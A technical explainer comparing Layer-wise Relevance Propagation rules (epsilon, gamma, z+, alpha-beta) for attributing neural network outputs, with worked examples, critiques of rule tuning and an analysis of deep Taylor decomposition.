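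The theorem does not cover LRP-0. In ReLU networks LRP-0 is linear, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Without biases it is also complete for a zero baseline, but the networks are not rich enough for the theorem. For example, a bias-free ReLU network with a single positive input can only compute a multiple of that input, so the score reveals the slope. Adding biases makes the networks rich enough, but LRP-0 is then no longer complete. In the saturated example, its scores add up to 0 although the output rose by 1 from the baseline.

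LRP-0 scores can be used to answer the question about small changes as long as the input is not zero, because dividing the score by the input gives the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is enough to answer such questions for sufficiently small changes. But because LRP-0 relies on the gradient at x, its scores do not capture the inputs' joint contribution in the saturated example.

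The theorem does not formally apply to the gamma rule, which is not linear because it favours positive terms even at a neuron that only adds separate functions together. But the one-input argument applies to any LRP rule that conserves relevance. If a rule passes the whole output down to a single input, that input's relevance equals the output whether the function is rising or falling at that point.

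Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. They estimate how many runs it takes to check whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. With about 20,000 runs, a test has a more than 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms.

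## How the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta settings change the scores

LRP-0 divides by each neuron's total, which can be small even when the terms in it are large. If one input adds 100 to a neuron and another subtracts 99, the total is 1. LRP-0 then passes 100 times the neuron's relevance to the first input and −99 times to the second. When such cancellation occurs over many layers, it can produce large scores of opposite sign. The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules change the division to limit this.

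In the running example, each rule below applies to the hidden layer. The output layer keeps LRP-0, so at (2, 1) h₁ always has a relevance of 1 and h₂ a relevance of 3.

### The epsilon rule

The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) ) · Rₖ

An active ReLU neuron has a positive total, so a positive ε moves the denominator away from zero. If the total can be negative, ε must have the same sign as the total.

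Under the epsilon rule, a neuron with total z passes on the fraction z/(z + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 1, h₁ passes on half of its relevance of 1, and h₂ passes on three quarters of its relevance of 3. The scores are (2.5, 0.25), so 1.25 of the output of 4 is lost. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues describe this loss as the purpose of the rule, because it removes most relevance from neurons whose inputs are weak or contradict each other, which makes the heatmap sparser. However, a score no longer represents a fraction of the output.

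The rule also removes some of the jumps in LRP-0. For f = ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, setting ε to 1 lowers the relevance of x from 10.1 to 0.92, and the relevance falls smoothly to zero as x approaches 10. But 0.92 is still about nine times the true contribution of 0.1. Setting ε to 10 would give exactly 0.1, but only because it cancels this neuron's bias of −10, so a neuron with a different bias would need a different ε.

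The effect of ε depends on the scale of the activations. If both inputs of the example are ten times larger, the output is 40 and ε = 1 removes 1.88 of it, or about 5%, compared with 31% at (2, 1). An ε that works in one layer can therefore be negligible or far too strong in another.

When ε is much larger than the totals, the fraction z/(z + ε) is close to z/ε, so each neuron's relevance is in effect multiplied by its total once more, and strongly active neurons dominate. In the example, the scores shrink towards zero and the ratio between them approaches 4 to 1.

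### The gamma and z+ rules

The gamma rule keeps conservation and enlarges the positive weights instead:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) ) · Rₖ

Here w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the positive term at h₁ doubles from 2 to 4 and the negative term stays at −1, so h₁ passes 4/3 to x₁ and −1/3 to x₂. All the terms at h₂ are positive and grow by the same factor, so its shares don't change. The scores are (3.33, 0.67).

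As γ grows, the negative terms lose all influence. The limit is the z+ rule, which divides relevance among the positive terms only:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ ) · Rₖ

The z+ rule gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 1. Although x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂ by the same amount, the rule counts only the increase. It therefore gives x₂ a quarter of the output at a point where the function is 2x₁.

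In this network, for all positive inputs with x₁ > x₂, the LRP-0 scores equal the credits in the Shapley calculation when x₁ is added first, and the z+ scores equal the credits when x₂ is added first. This match is a coincidence of the example and doesn't follow from the rules themselves. Increasing gamma moves the scores from the LRP-0 values toward the z+ values, and because the Shapley values average the two orders, some gamma reproduces them.

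Samek and colleagues recommend favouring positive terms in convolutional layers. Stacking many of these layers makes it hard to identify the positive or negative effect of a single pixel, so they consider it more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels. They add that the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume non-negative input activations. If an activation is negative, a positive weight produces a negative term, so gamma enlarges a negative term instead of a positive one.

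Like epsilon, gamma makes the scores more stable. LRP-0 gives scores of (4, 0) at the input (2, 1.99) and (2, 2.01) at the input (2, 2.01), although the output changes only from 4 to 4.01. With γ = 1, the scores at the first input are (2.02, 1.98), so the jump disappears. However, the Shapley values at both inputs are close to (3, 1), so by that definition each of the smoother scores is still wrong by about 1.

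### The alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately over the positive and negative terms:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( α · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ ) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

The superscript minus keeps only negative terms. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ passes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. h₂ passes twice its relevance through its positive terms, 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, but has no negative terms to receive the balancing −3. The scores are therefore (6, 1), which add up to 7 instead of 4.

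An implementation can restore conservation by switching to α = 1 and β = 0 at neurons without negative terms. In the example this gives (4, 0), the same scores as LRP-0. The scores match because LRP-0 is itself an alpha-beta rule in which each neuron's own terms determine α. Let p be the sum of the positive terms at a neuron without a bias, and n the absolute value of the sum of the negative terms. LRP-0 passes p/(p − n) of the relevance through the positive terms, so α is 2 at h₁ and 1 at h₂. The gamma rule works the same way with (1 + γ)p in place of p, which lowers α at h₁ to 4/3 when γ = 1.

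With a fixed α, the split of relevance between positive and negative terms doesn't depend on how much they cancel. Under α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron passes −1 times its relevance through its negative term whether its terms are +100 and −1 or +100 and −99.

Fixing α = 2, β = 1 may also cause trouble in deep networks, because positive and negative shares of 2 and −1 can triple the total absolute relevance at every layer. Consistent with this, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier from the early 2010s, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Samek and colleagues suggest trying α = 1, β = 0 first in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, because it leaves no parameter to choose.

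| Rule in the hidden layer, at (2, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| z+ (α = 1, β = 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

### Relevance for inputs without any effect

One could defend some credit for x₂ in the running example, because x₂ would matter if x₁ were absent. A small change to the network removes that defence:

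y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

For non-negative inputs, this equals x₁. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give x₂ a score of zero, whatever its value.

At (2, 1) the hidden neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and the output is 2. LRP-0 gives these neurons relevances of 3 and −1. The first passes 1 to x₂ and the second passes −1, so x₂ scores 0. The z+ rule, used in both layers, gives the second neuron no relevance and produces scores of (1.33, 0.67), so a third of the output is attributed to an input that has no effect on it. With γ = 1 in both layers, the scores are (1.6, 0.4). Even ε = 1 in the hidden layer alone gives x₂ a relevance of 0.25, because the second neuron has the smaller activation and so loses a larger fraction of its relevance.

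The zero for x₂ depends on two paths cancelling exactly, so any rule that weights the paths differently can produce a nonzero score. Trained networks also contain many paths of opposite sign, so similar errors are plausible there, though this example doesn't show how large they are. Using only positive terms in many layers can also make the heatmap almost independent of the later layers.

### No single gamma fits every input

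With γ = 0.5 the running example reproduces the Shapley values at (2, 1) exactly. At (3, 1) the output is 6 and the Shapley values are (5.5, 0.5), but γ = 0.5 gives (5.57, 0.43). An exact match there requires γ = 2/3. For any positive input with x₁ > x₂, the required value is

γ = 1 − x₂/x₁

Keeping γ = 0.5 gives a small error at (3, 1) but a larger one at (2, 1.9), where the rule gives (2.27, 1.73) and the Shapley values are (3.05, 0.95). When x₂ is larger than x₁, no gamma gives the Shapley values. At (1, 2), for example, h₁ is inactive and the only active neuron has no negative terms, so every gamma gives (1, 2), while the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5).

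A single gamma for a whole dataset is therefore a compromise between the values that suit different inputs, even in a network with two hidden neurons. It can reduce the average error under a given definition of contribution, but it doesn't make the gamma rule a method for computing contributions under that definition.

### How gamma limits amplification

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, work out how strongly a neuron amplifies relevance under the gamma rule. With p and n as before, the positive terms grow to (1 + γ)p and the total becomes (1 + γ)p − n. The shares still add up to 1, but their absolute sizes add up to

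((1 + γ)p + n) / ((1 + γ)p − n) = 1 + 2c/(1 − c + γ), with c = n/p

At h₁, p is 2 and n is 1, so c is ½. For γ = 0 the formula gives 3, which matches the shares of 2 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 3. For γ = 1 it gives 5/3, which matches the shares of 4/3 and −1/3 in the same way. At h₂, c is zero, so there is no amplification at any γ.

Gamma has the most effect when the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Raising γ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the factor from 199 to 19 at c = 0.99, but only from 3 to 2.67 at c = 0.5. A small gamma therefore removes the most extreme amplification, and Maess and colleagues note that further increases soon bring little benefit.

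Multiplying together the largest factor from each layer gives an upper bound on the total absolute relevance per unit of output. For ten layers with c = ½, the bound is 59,049 at γ = 0 and about 165 at γ = 1. The actual total can be well below the bound because messages of opposite sign cancel when they are added at a neuron. In the running example, the bound for LRP-0 is 12, but the absolute values of the scores (4, 0) sum to 4.

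Low amplification alone does not make a good explanation, because a method that spread the output evenly over all pixels would amplify nothing but give every class the same heatmap. Maess and colleagues therefore measure two properties together. For one image, they compute a heatmap for each of the network's outputs, scale each heatmap to add up to 1, and use the heatmaps as the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions.

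A large first singular value means that some combinations of outputs produce very large relevances, which the paper treats as instability. If all the others are zero, the heatmaps of all classes are multiples of one another. The combined score is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, divided by the first singular value.

Maess and colleagues tested the combined score on 100 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with a small convolutional network. At γ = 0.005, the heatmaps were noisy but differed between classes. At γ = 0.3, they were smooth but differed little between classes. The score was best at γ = 0.04 for both networks. They also looked for the best gamma using a deletion test, which removed the most relevant 5% of the pixels, and using entropy, which is low when relevance is concentrated on few pixels.

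| Measure | Best γ, ImageNet | Best γ, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and sensitivity combined | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Deletion test | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All three measures give their best scores at a gamma well below 1, but on ImageNet the best values differ by a factor of more than seven. The setting that scored best on the deletion test produced heatmaps that were hard to tell apart across classes. One likely reason is that the test tracks the score of a single class, so a heatmap's result doesn't suffer if it resembles those of other classes.

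The combined score uses only the heatmaps, so a method can score well without using the network at all. For example, a method could give all the relevance for class 1 to the first pixel, all the relevance for class 2 to the second pixel, and so on. Its singular values would all equal 1, and with 1,000 classes it would score about 31.6, while the best LRP setting on ImageNet scored 1.24. For heatmaps that already depend on the network, the score can identify noise and loss of class information, but it provides no evidence that they match any definition of a contribution.

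### Removing the denominator

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, respond to small denominators by leaving the total out of the rule. In a fully connected layer, their rule is

Rⱼ = (1/N) · Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖRₖ

where N is the number of neurons that feed the layer. It has no parameter to tune. Nothing is divided by a small total, except where a residual network rejoins its skip connections, at which point the method rescales each branch by a ratio of sums.

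With Relative LRP in both layers of the running example, the hidden neurons receive 2 and 6 and the inputs receive (8, 2), or (3.2, 0.8) when rescaled to the output of 4. The epsilon rule approaches the same 4 to 1 ratio for large ε, because once ε is much larger than every total, it divides everything in a layer by nearly the same number. For fully connected layers, Relative LRP is therefore the large-ε limit of the epsilon rule, up to a common factor. It avoids small denominators but strongly favors paths through highly active neurons. At (2, 1), for example, h₂ accounts for three quarters of the output but nine tenths of the relevance that reaches the inputs.

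Nyiri and Gibaru say that conservation still holds up to a factor. That factor is 2.5 at (2, 1), where the scores add up to 10, and 5 at (3, 1), where they add up to 30. A factor that can change from input to input makes this property very weak, because any scores with a non-zero sum can be rescaled to add up to the output.

To compare the rules, Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the most relevant pixels of modified MNIST digits, blacked out the rest and measured how often the network still recognized the digit. Accuracy quickly passed 95% for every rule as they kept more pixels. They prefer their own rule partly because its highest scores fall on the digit itself, which is better evidence that its explanations look plausible than that they are faithful to the network.

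### Composites

Many users of LRP apply different rules to different layers, a combination called a composite. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses heatmaps to find image classifiers that rely on accidental cues, applies the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and a special rule for pixels at the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended a similar composite in 2020, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which tests explanation methods for geoscience, they proposed it as "best practice" for deep convolutional networks.

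Samek and colleagues, drawing on this work and a 2019 overview by Montavon and colleagues, explain the choice of rule by a layer's position. Near the output, the function from the layer to the output is simple, so LRP-0 or a small epsilon can follow it closely without much noise. Further down, the stacked convolutional layers make the gradient erratic, and favoring positive terms smooths the result. At the input, pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, which violates the gamma rule's assumption of non-negative inputs.

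The usual pixel rule is the zᴮ rule, which uses the lowest possible value l and the highest possible value h of each pixel. It replaces each term xᵢwᵢⱼ by

xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

If the inputs of the running example can range from 0 to 3, the rule gives (2.5, 1.5). At h₁, x₂ has a negative weight but receives positive relevance, because its value of 1 suppresses the neuron less than 3 would. In effect, the rule compares each pixel with the value that would suppress the neuron most. This baseline may be reasonable for pixels, but it differs from a zero baseline and changes from neuron to neuron.

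These arguments explain why a composite might produce stable and readable heatmaps. They don't derive the composite from a definition of contribution, although its developers also offer a justification based on Taylor expansions. Whether composites are more faithful therefore has to be tested, and the results have varied between tasks.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses a network that answers questions about synthetic scenes of geometric shapes, where the locations of the relevant objects are known. It compares single rules applied throughout the network with combinations that use epsilon in the last three layers, or in all the fully connected layers, and α = 1, β = 0 in the rest. Samek and colleagues report that α = 1, β = 0 throughout did best. They add that this setting is usually not selective enough on ordinary image classifiers but works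 well for deciding which parts of a network to prune, and that the epsilon rule works well on a convolutional network for text.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) found the opposite order in networks trained on synthetic graphs with planted signals. When the signal formed a hub, a pathway or a cascade, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked a planted node first and placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on planted nodes. The alpha-beta and z+ rules did consistently worse. The networks were almost perfectly accurate on these graphs, so they likely used the planted nodes, which makes the comparison some evidence of how faithful the rules are. With a very sparse signal, no rule ranked a planted node first in more than about a third of cases. Accuracy also fell to about 80%, so the networks themselves may have missed part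 of the signal.

### Searching for good settings

Because no rule is best in every case, Samek and colleagues suggest searching over rules and parameters when the task has an objective measure of quality. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) combines such a search with canonization, which rewrites a network into an equivalent standard form. In *EVO-LRP* (2025), Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues describe earlier searches as grid searches, often limited to one type of rule and a fixed list of values.

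EVO-LRP replaces grid search with an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidate settings, scores the resulting heatmaps, and shifts its sampling towards the better candidates. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied one rule to all layers of VGG-16 but let its parameters differ between layers. They tuned the settings on 64 ImageNet images and evaluated them on the ImageNet validation set. Tuning and evaluation used the same three measures: faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity to small changes in the image.

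| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| Tuned epsilon rule | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Tuned alpha-beta rule | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |

The alpha-beta rule's large apparent gain is hard to interpret because the reported scores do not fit the paper's definitions. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet the tuned alpha-beta rule scores 1.46. Their sparseness formula divides the sum of the absolute relevances by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is at least 1 and rises as relevance spreads out, but all the reported values are below 1 and they treat higher values as better. The code must have computed something other than the printed formulas.

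The tuned epsilon rule scored 0.058, against 0.086 for LRP-0, which is also odd. LRP-0 is the epsilon rule with ε near zero, so a successful search for faithfulness should do at least about as well. The permitted range may have excluded small values of ε, the search may have failed, or the settings may not have carried over from the 64 tuning images.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* chooses its rules using a deletion test of faithfulness. The test removes genes from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and takes the difference between the areas under the two output curves. The candidates include two versions of LRP for transformers: CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, and AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through them.

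| Method (higher is better) | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

In the deletion test, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on two of the models and worse on the third, so the final rule set for each model uses the method that did better on it. The same test was also the evidence that LRP was the most faithful method available.

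### Tuning on the measure that certifies the result

Using the same measure to choose a rule and to demonstrate its quality is circular in two ways. First, the settings may fit the particular images or cells in the tuning set, which inflates the score. Testing on new data corrects for this. Second, the measure may capture something other than the contribution a reader has in mind, and new data do not fix that. A rule tuned on a deletion test should do well on deletion tests, so its high score is mainly evidence that the search for good settings worked.

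The running example shows both problems. Tuning the gamma rule to match the Shapley values at (2, 1) gives γ = 0.5, with zero error. Testing that setting at a second point, (2, 1.9), reveals an error of 0.78 on each input. Tuning to match integrated gradients at (2, 1) would give γ = 0 instead, and more data would not show which of the two targets is right.

Zhang and colleagues found that the alpha-beta rule produced heatmaps covering broad regions when tuned for faithfulness or low sensitivity, but marked the edges of objects with sharp positive and negative relevance when tuned for sparseness. The network was the same each time, so the choice of objective accounts for the difference. Comparisons with untuned methods are also uneven, because the alpha-beta rule had parameters in every layer to adjust to the three measures, while LRP-0 had none.

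In the single-cell study, the circularity probably did not change the main conclusion. Both versions of LRP beat integrated gradients and gradient × input on all three models, so choosing the worse version would still have left LRP ahead. But the margin is thin on the Pythia model, where AttnLRP leads integrated gradients by 0.123 and about two thirds of that lead comes from choosing AttnLRP over CP-LRP.

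The same study also includes a check that doesn't depend on the selection measure. In a second task, the model predicts how cells respond when a gene is turned up or down. The study removed the input identifying the targeted gene and compared the resulting changes in the output with that input's relevance. The two agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Replacing AttnLRP with CP-LRP in part of this model hardly changed the ranking of genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two versions of the scores. The ranking therefore depended little on the choice between these rules, although their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

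Tuning is acceptable when researchers first fix a definition of contribution and then use LRP as a fast approximation to it. For example, they could do the heavy computation of Shapley values for a few hundred inputs, choose the gamma that brings the LRP scores closest to those values, and report the remaining error on inputs not used to choose gamma. That error would show how far the LRP scores can be trusted as estimates of Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their attributions, including the conservation rule. Researchers who tune LRP should also report the measure they used to select the settings, because a different measure could have led to different scores.

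## Deep Taylor decomposition and other justifications of the rules

Searching for the rule that scores best on some measure doesn't explain why relevance should be divided that way. The best-known attempt to explain this is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2015 and published in full in 2017. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations one layer down and approximates that function with a Taylor expansion. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) notes that people typically design LRP rules heuristically, whereas deep Taylor decomposition derives them, and that some of the heuristic rules also turned out to have a Taylor interpretation.

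### Root points and search directions

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function g near a reference point ã by its value there plus one linear term per input:

g(a) ≈ g(ã) + Σᵢ (aᵢ − ãᵢ) · ∂g/∂aᵢ(ã)

If g(ã) is zero, ã is called a root point. The constant term then vanishes, and g(a) splits into one term for each input, which can serve as that input's relevance. The approximation is exact if g is linear between ã and a.

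Take a single neuron g = ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + b) with a positive total z. Its root points lie on the boundary where the total is zero. To find one, start at a and move backward along a search direction v until the total reaches zero:

ã = a − (z / Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ) · v

The ReLU has no derivative exactly on the boundary, so the derivation uses the slope on the active side, which is wᵢ. The relevance of input i is then

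Rᵢ = wᵢ(aᵢ − ãᵢ) = (wᵢvᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ) · R

where R is the neuron's relevance, here equal to z. The shares add up to one for every v, so the search direction alone determines the rule. For the z+ rule, v equals the activation where the weight is positive and zero elsewhere. For the gamma rule, v equals the activation everywhere, enlarged by 1 + γ where the weight is positive.

In the running example at (2, 1), the root points of h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lie on the line x₁ = x₂. If the inputs can't be negative, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has only one root point, (0, 0), so h₂ passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ under every rule. The rules differ only in the root point they imply for h₁.

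| Rule in the hidden layer | vᵢ where wᵢ > 0 | vᵢ where wᵢ < 0 | Root point of h₁ | Scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | aᵢ | aᵢ | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 1.5aᵢ | aᵢ | (0.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 0.5) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2aᵢ | aᵢ | (0.67, 0.67) | (3.33, 0.67) |
| z+ | aᵢ | 0 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| zᴮ, inputs from 0 to 3 | aᵢ | aᵢ − 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |

Every row exactly decomposes the same two activations, but the derivations compare h₁ with its value at different points. The z+ rule compares h₁ with its value at (1, 1) and h₂ with its value at (0, 0), so the scores (3, 1) don't come from a single baseline. By contrast, each of the three definitions of a contribution uses one baseline for the whole network.

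Montavon and colleagues originally chose the search direction based on the values the inputs can take. The z+ rule suits non-negative activations because its root point is also non-negative, as long as the bias is zero or negative. For pixels, they keep the root point within the range of pixel values, which gives the zᴮ rule. For inputs that can take any value, they suggest v = w, which gives the nearest root point and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. In the example, this w² rule gives (2, 2), with a root point for h₂ at (0.5, −0.5).

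The range of the inputs doesn't determine the root point, however. Any point (r, r) with r ≥ 0 is a non-negative root point of h₁ and gives the scores (4 − r, r). Choosing r = 0.5 reproduces the Shapley values, while r = 1000 gives (−996, 1000). *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual criterion that the root point should make the constant term small, but that term is zero for all of these points.

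A positive bias creates another difficulty. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) at (2, 1), the search direction v = a leads to the root point (−0.67, −0.33) and to scores of 2.67 and 1.33, the same scores that LRP-0 gives if the bias is left out of the denominator. They add up to 4, which is how much the output rises between the root point and the input. But if zero represents an absent input, the output is already 1 when both inputs are absent, so it rises by only 3.

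### The assumption for deep networks

The derivation requires the relevance of a neuron to be a ReLU of a weighted sum. This is true of a ReLU output neuron, whose relevance is its activation. Lower down, a neuron's relevance also depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues therefore assume that

Rₖ = aₖ · cₖ

where cₖ is positive and locally constant. The factor can then move inside the ReLU, so the relevance behaves like a neuron with rescaled weights and a rescaled bias. Since cₖ cancels from the shares, the single-neuron rules apply in every layer, and nobody has to compute a root point.

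Under the z+ rule, the factor for neuron j is

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · Rₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺

In a wide network, both sums have many terms, so changing a single activation should barely change cⱼ. The assumption is therefore plausible very close to the input. But a root point can be far away, and moving there can change many activations at once.

The running example satisfies the assumption exactly. Its output is h₁ + h₂, so both factors are 1 at every input. The assumption fails if the output neuron has a threshold:

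y′ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3)

At (2, 1), y′ is 1. The z+ rule gives h₁ a relevance of 0.25 and h₂ a relevance of 0.75, so both factors are 0.25. But in general, both equal 1 − 3/(h₁ + h₂), which falls to zero when h₁ + h₂ falls to 3. The z+ rule still implies the root points (1, 1) and (0, 0), where h₁ + h₂ is 2 and 0 respectively, so the output neuron is inactive at both.

The resulting scores, (0.75, 0.25), add up to the output. Near (2, 1), though, the network computes 2x₁ − 3, and leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give (1, 0). The z+ rule therefore gives a quarter of the output to an input that contributes nothing under any of the three definitions.

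Montavon and colleagues recommended keeping biases at zero or below so that the origin would be a root point. The bias of −3 follows this recommendation, and the output is zero at the origin. However, the gradient is also zero there, so an expansion around the origin would give neither input any relevance. Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf use a similar counterexample, with biases of −1, in their detailed 2022 critique of deep Taylor decomposition.

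### Four propositions about the recursion

Sixt and Landgraf don't assume a constant factor in their main results. They analyse the general procedure, which expands the relevance function of the top layer, then expands the resulting functions one layer down, and continues to the input.

Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition restricts where the root points can be. A Taylor expansion around a root point ã describes the function at a only if both points lie on the same linear piece. They prove that the linear pieces of a relevance function are never larger than those of the network above it, so root points for the input must lie in the input's own linear region. This weakens one of the original motivations for working layer by layer, that good root points should be easier to find for small functions than for the whole network.

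In the network with output y′, the linear region around (2, 1) ends at x₁ = 1.5. The point (1.5, 1) on that edge is a root point of the whole network. Expanding y′ there gives x₁ a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the gradient times the distance from the root point, and gives x₂ a score of 0. These scores agree with all three definitions.

The second proposition concerns root points that stay fixed while the activations change slightly. With such root points, the whole recursion reduces to

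Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x̃) + (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

If the root point x̃ is zero and has no relevance, the decomposition is gradient × input, the formula LRP-0 reduces to in ReLU networks. Using a fixed root point for each linear region would require only one search per region, but the scores would then depend on the same gradient whose abrupt changes deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to avoid.

The formula has one root point x̃ for the whole input layer, whereas the LRP rules imply a separate one for each neuron. In the original running example, if the root point of h₁ is (1, 1) and that of h₂ is (0, 0) for every input, the scores at (2, 1) are (3, 1), although the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero. So the second proposition doesn't show that every rule with fixed root points reduces to the gradient, because a rule can use different root points for different neurons.

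The third proposition covers root points that depend on the activations. Each expansion differentiates the relevance function of the layer above, which contains the root point, so the root point's derivative enters the scores one layer down. Deep Taylor decomposition barely restricts this derivative, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that suitable root points can justify any explanation.

The network with output y′ shows how this happens. Suppose two people both choose (1, 2) as the root point for the hidden activations (1, 3). It is valid because 1 + 2 − 3 is zero, and it gives h₁ a relevance of 0 and h₂ a relevance of 1. The two people use different formulas for how the root point moves:

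| Root point as a function of h₁ | Relevance of h₂ | The same in terms of the inputs | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h₁, 3 − h₁) | h₁ + h₂ − 3 | 2x₁ − 3 | (1, 0) |
| (2 − h₁, 1 + h₁) | h₂ − h₁ − 1 | 2x₂ − 1 | (0, 1) |

Both formulas give the root point (1, 2) when h₁ is 1. Their coordinates always add up to 3, so the output neuron's total at the root point is always zero. At this input, h₁ has no relevance to pass on under either formula. The relevance of h₂ is 1 under both, but as a function of the inputs it depends only on x₁ under the first formula and only on x₂ under the second. The first derivation therefore attributes the whole output to x₁, and the second attributes it to x₂. In both derivations, the root points for the input can lie in the correct linear region or on its edge, for example at (1.5, 1) and (2, 0.5).

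Smooth activation functions avoid the hard boundaries between linear regions, where an expansion breaks down, but they require higher-order derivatives, as the fourth proposition describes. With an activation such as the softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), every expansion differentiates a function that already contains derivatives, so a network with n layers requires derivatives up to order n. In a ReLU network, the second and higher derivatives are zero inside a linear region, so this problem doesn't arise.

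Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these chains of derivatives behave, so this is an obstacle to the approach and not a proof that it must fail. Making the softplus more like a ReLU doesn't help. The sharper version ln(1 + e^(sz))/s approaches the ReLU as s grows, but its second derivative at zero, s/4, grows without limit.

### Where the root points lie in practice

Sixt and Landgraf also computed the root points that the usual rules imply. Their ReLU network had ten inputs, three layers of ten units, random weights, and biases of zero or below. They tested LRP-0, the gamma rule with γ = 1, the w² rule and the z+ rule on 1,000 random inputs, keeping only those with an output above 0.1. They then checked whether the network's gradient at each root point was the same as at the input.

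If all root points lay in the correct region, every gradient would match. For the gamma rule, only 38.7% of gradients matched, and none of the four rules reached 100%. The share of root points in the correct region may be even lower, because two separate linear regions can have the same gradient. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output at the gamma rule's root point was exactly the same as at the input, so the root point can't explain the output.

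The network was small and untrained, so these percentages don't indicate how often root points miss the correct region in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, but they didn't measure this. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee valid root points. A programming error is unlikely, because the relevances matched those from Captum, a library of attribution methods, to within 10⁻⁸.

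### Wrong derivations and wrong scores

A flawed derivation can still produce correct scores. In the network with output y′, using the search direction v = a in both layers assigns relevance 0.25 to h₁ and 0.75 to h₂. h₁ then passes 0.5 to the first input and −0.25 to the second, while h₂ passes 0.5 and 0.25. The resulting scores, (1, 0), match all three definitions of a contribution. The derivation is flawed because both hidden neurons have their root point at (0, 0), outside the linear region of the input (2, 1).

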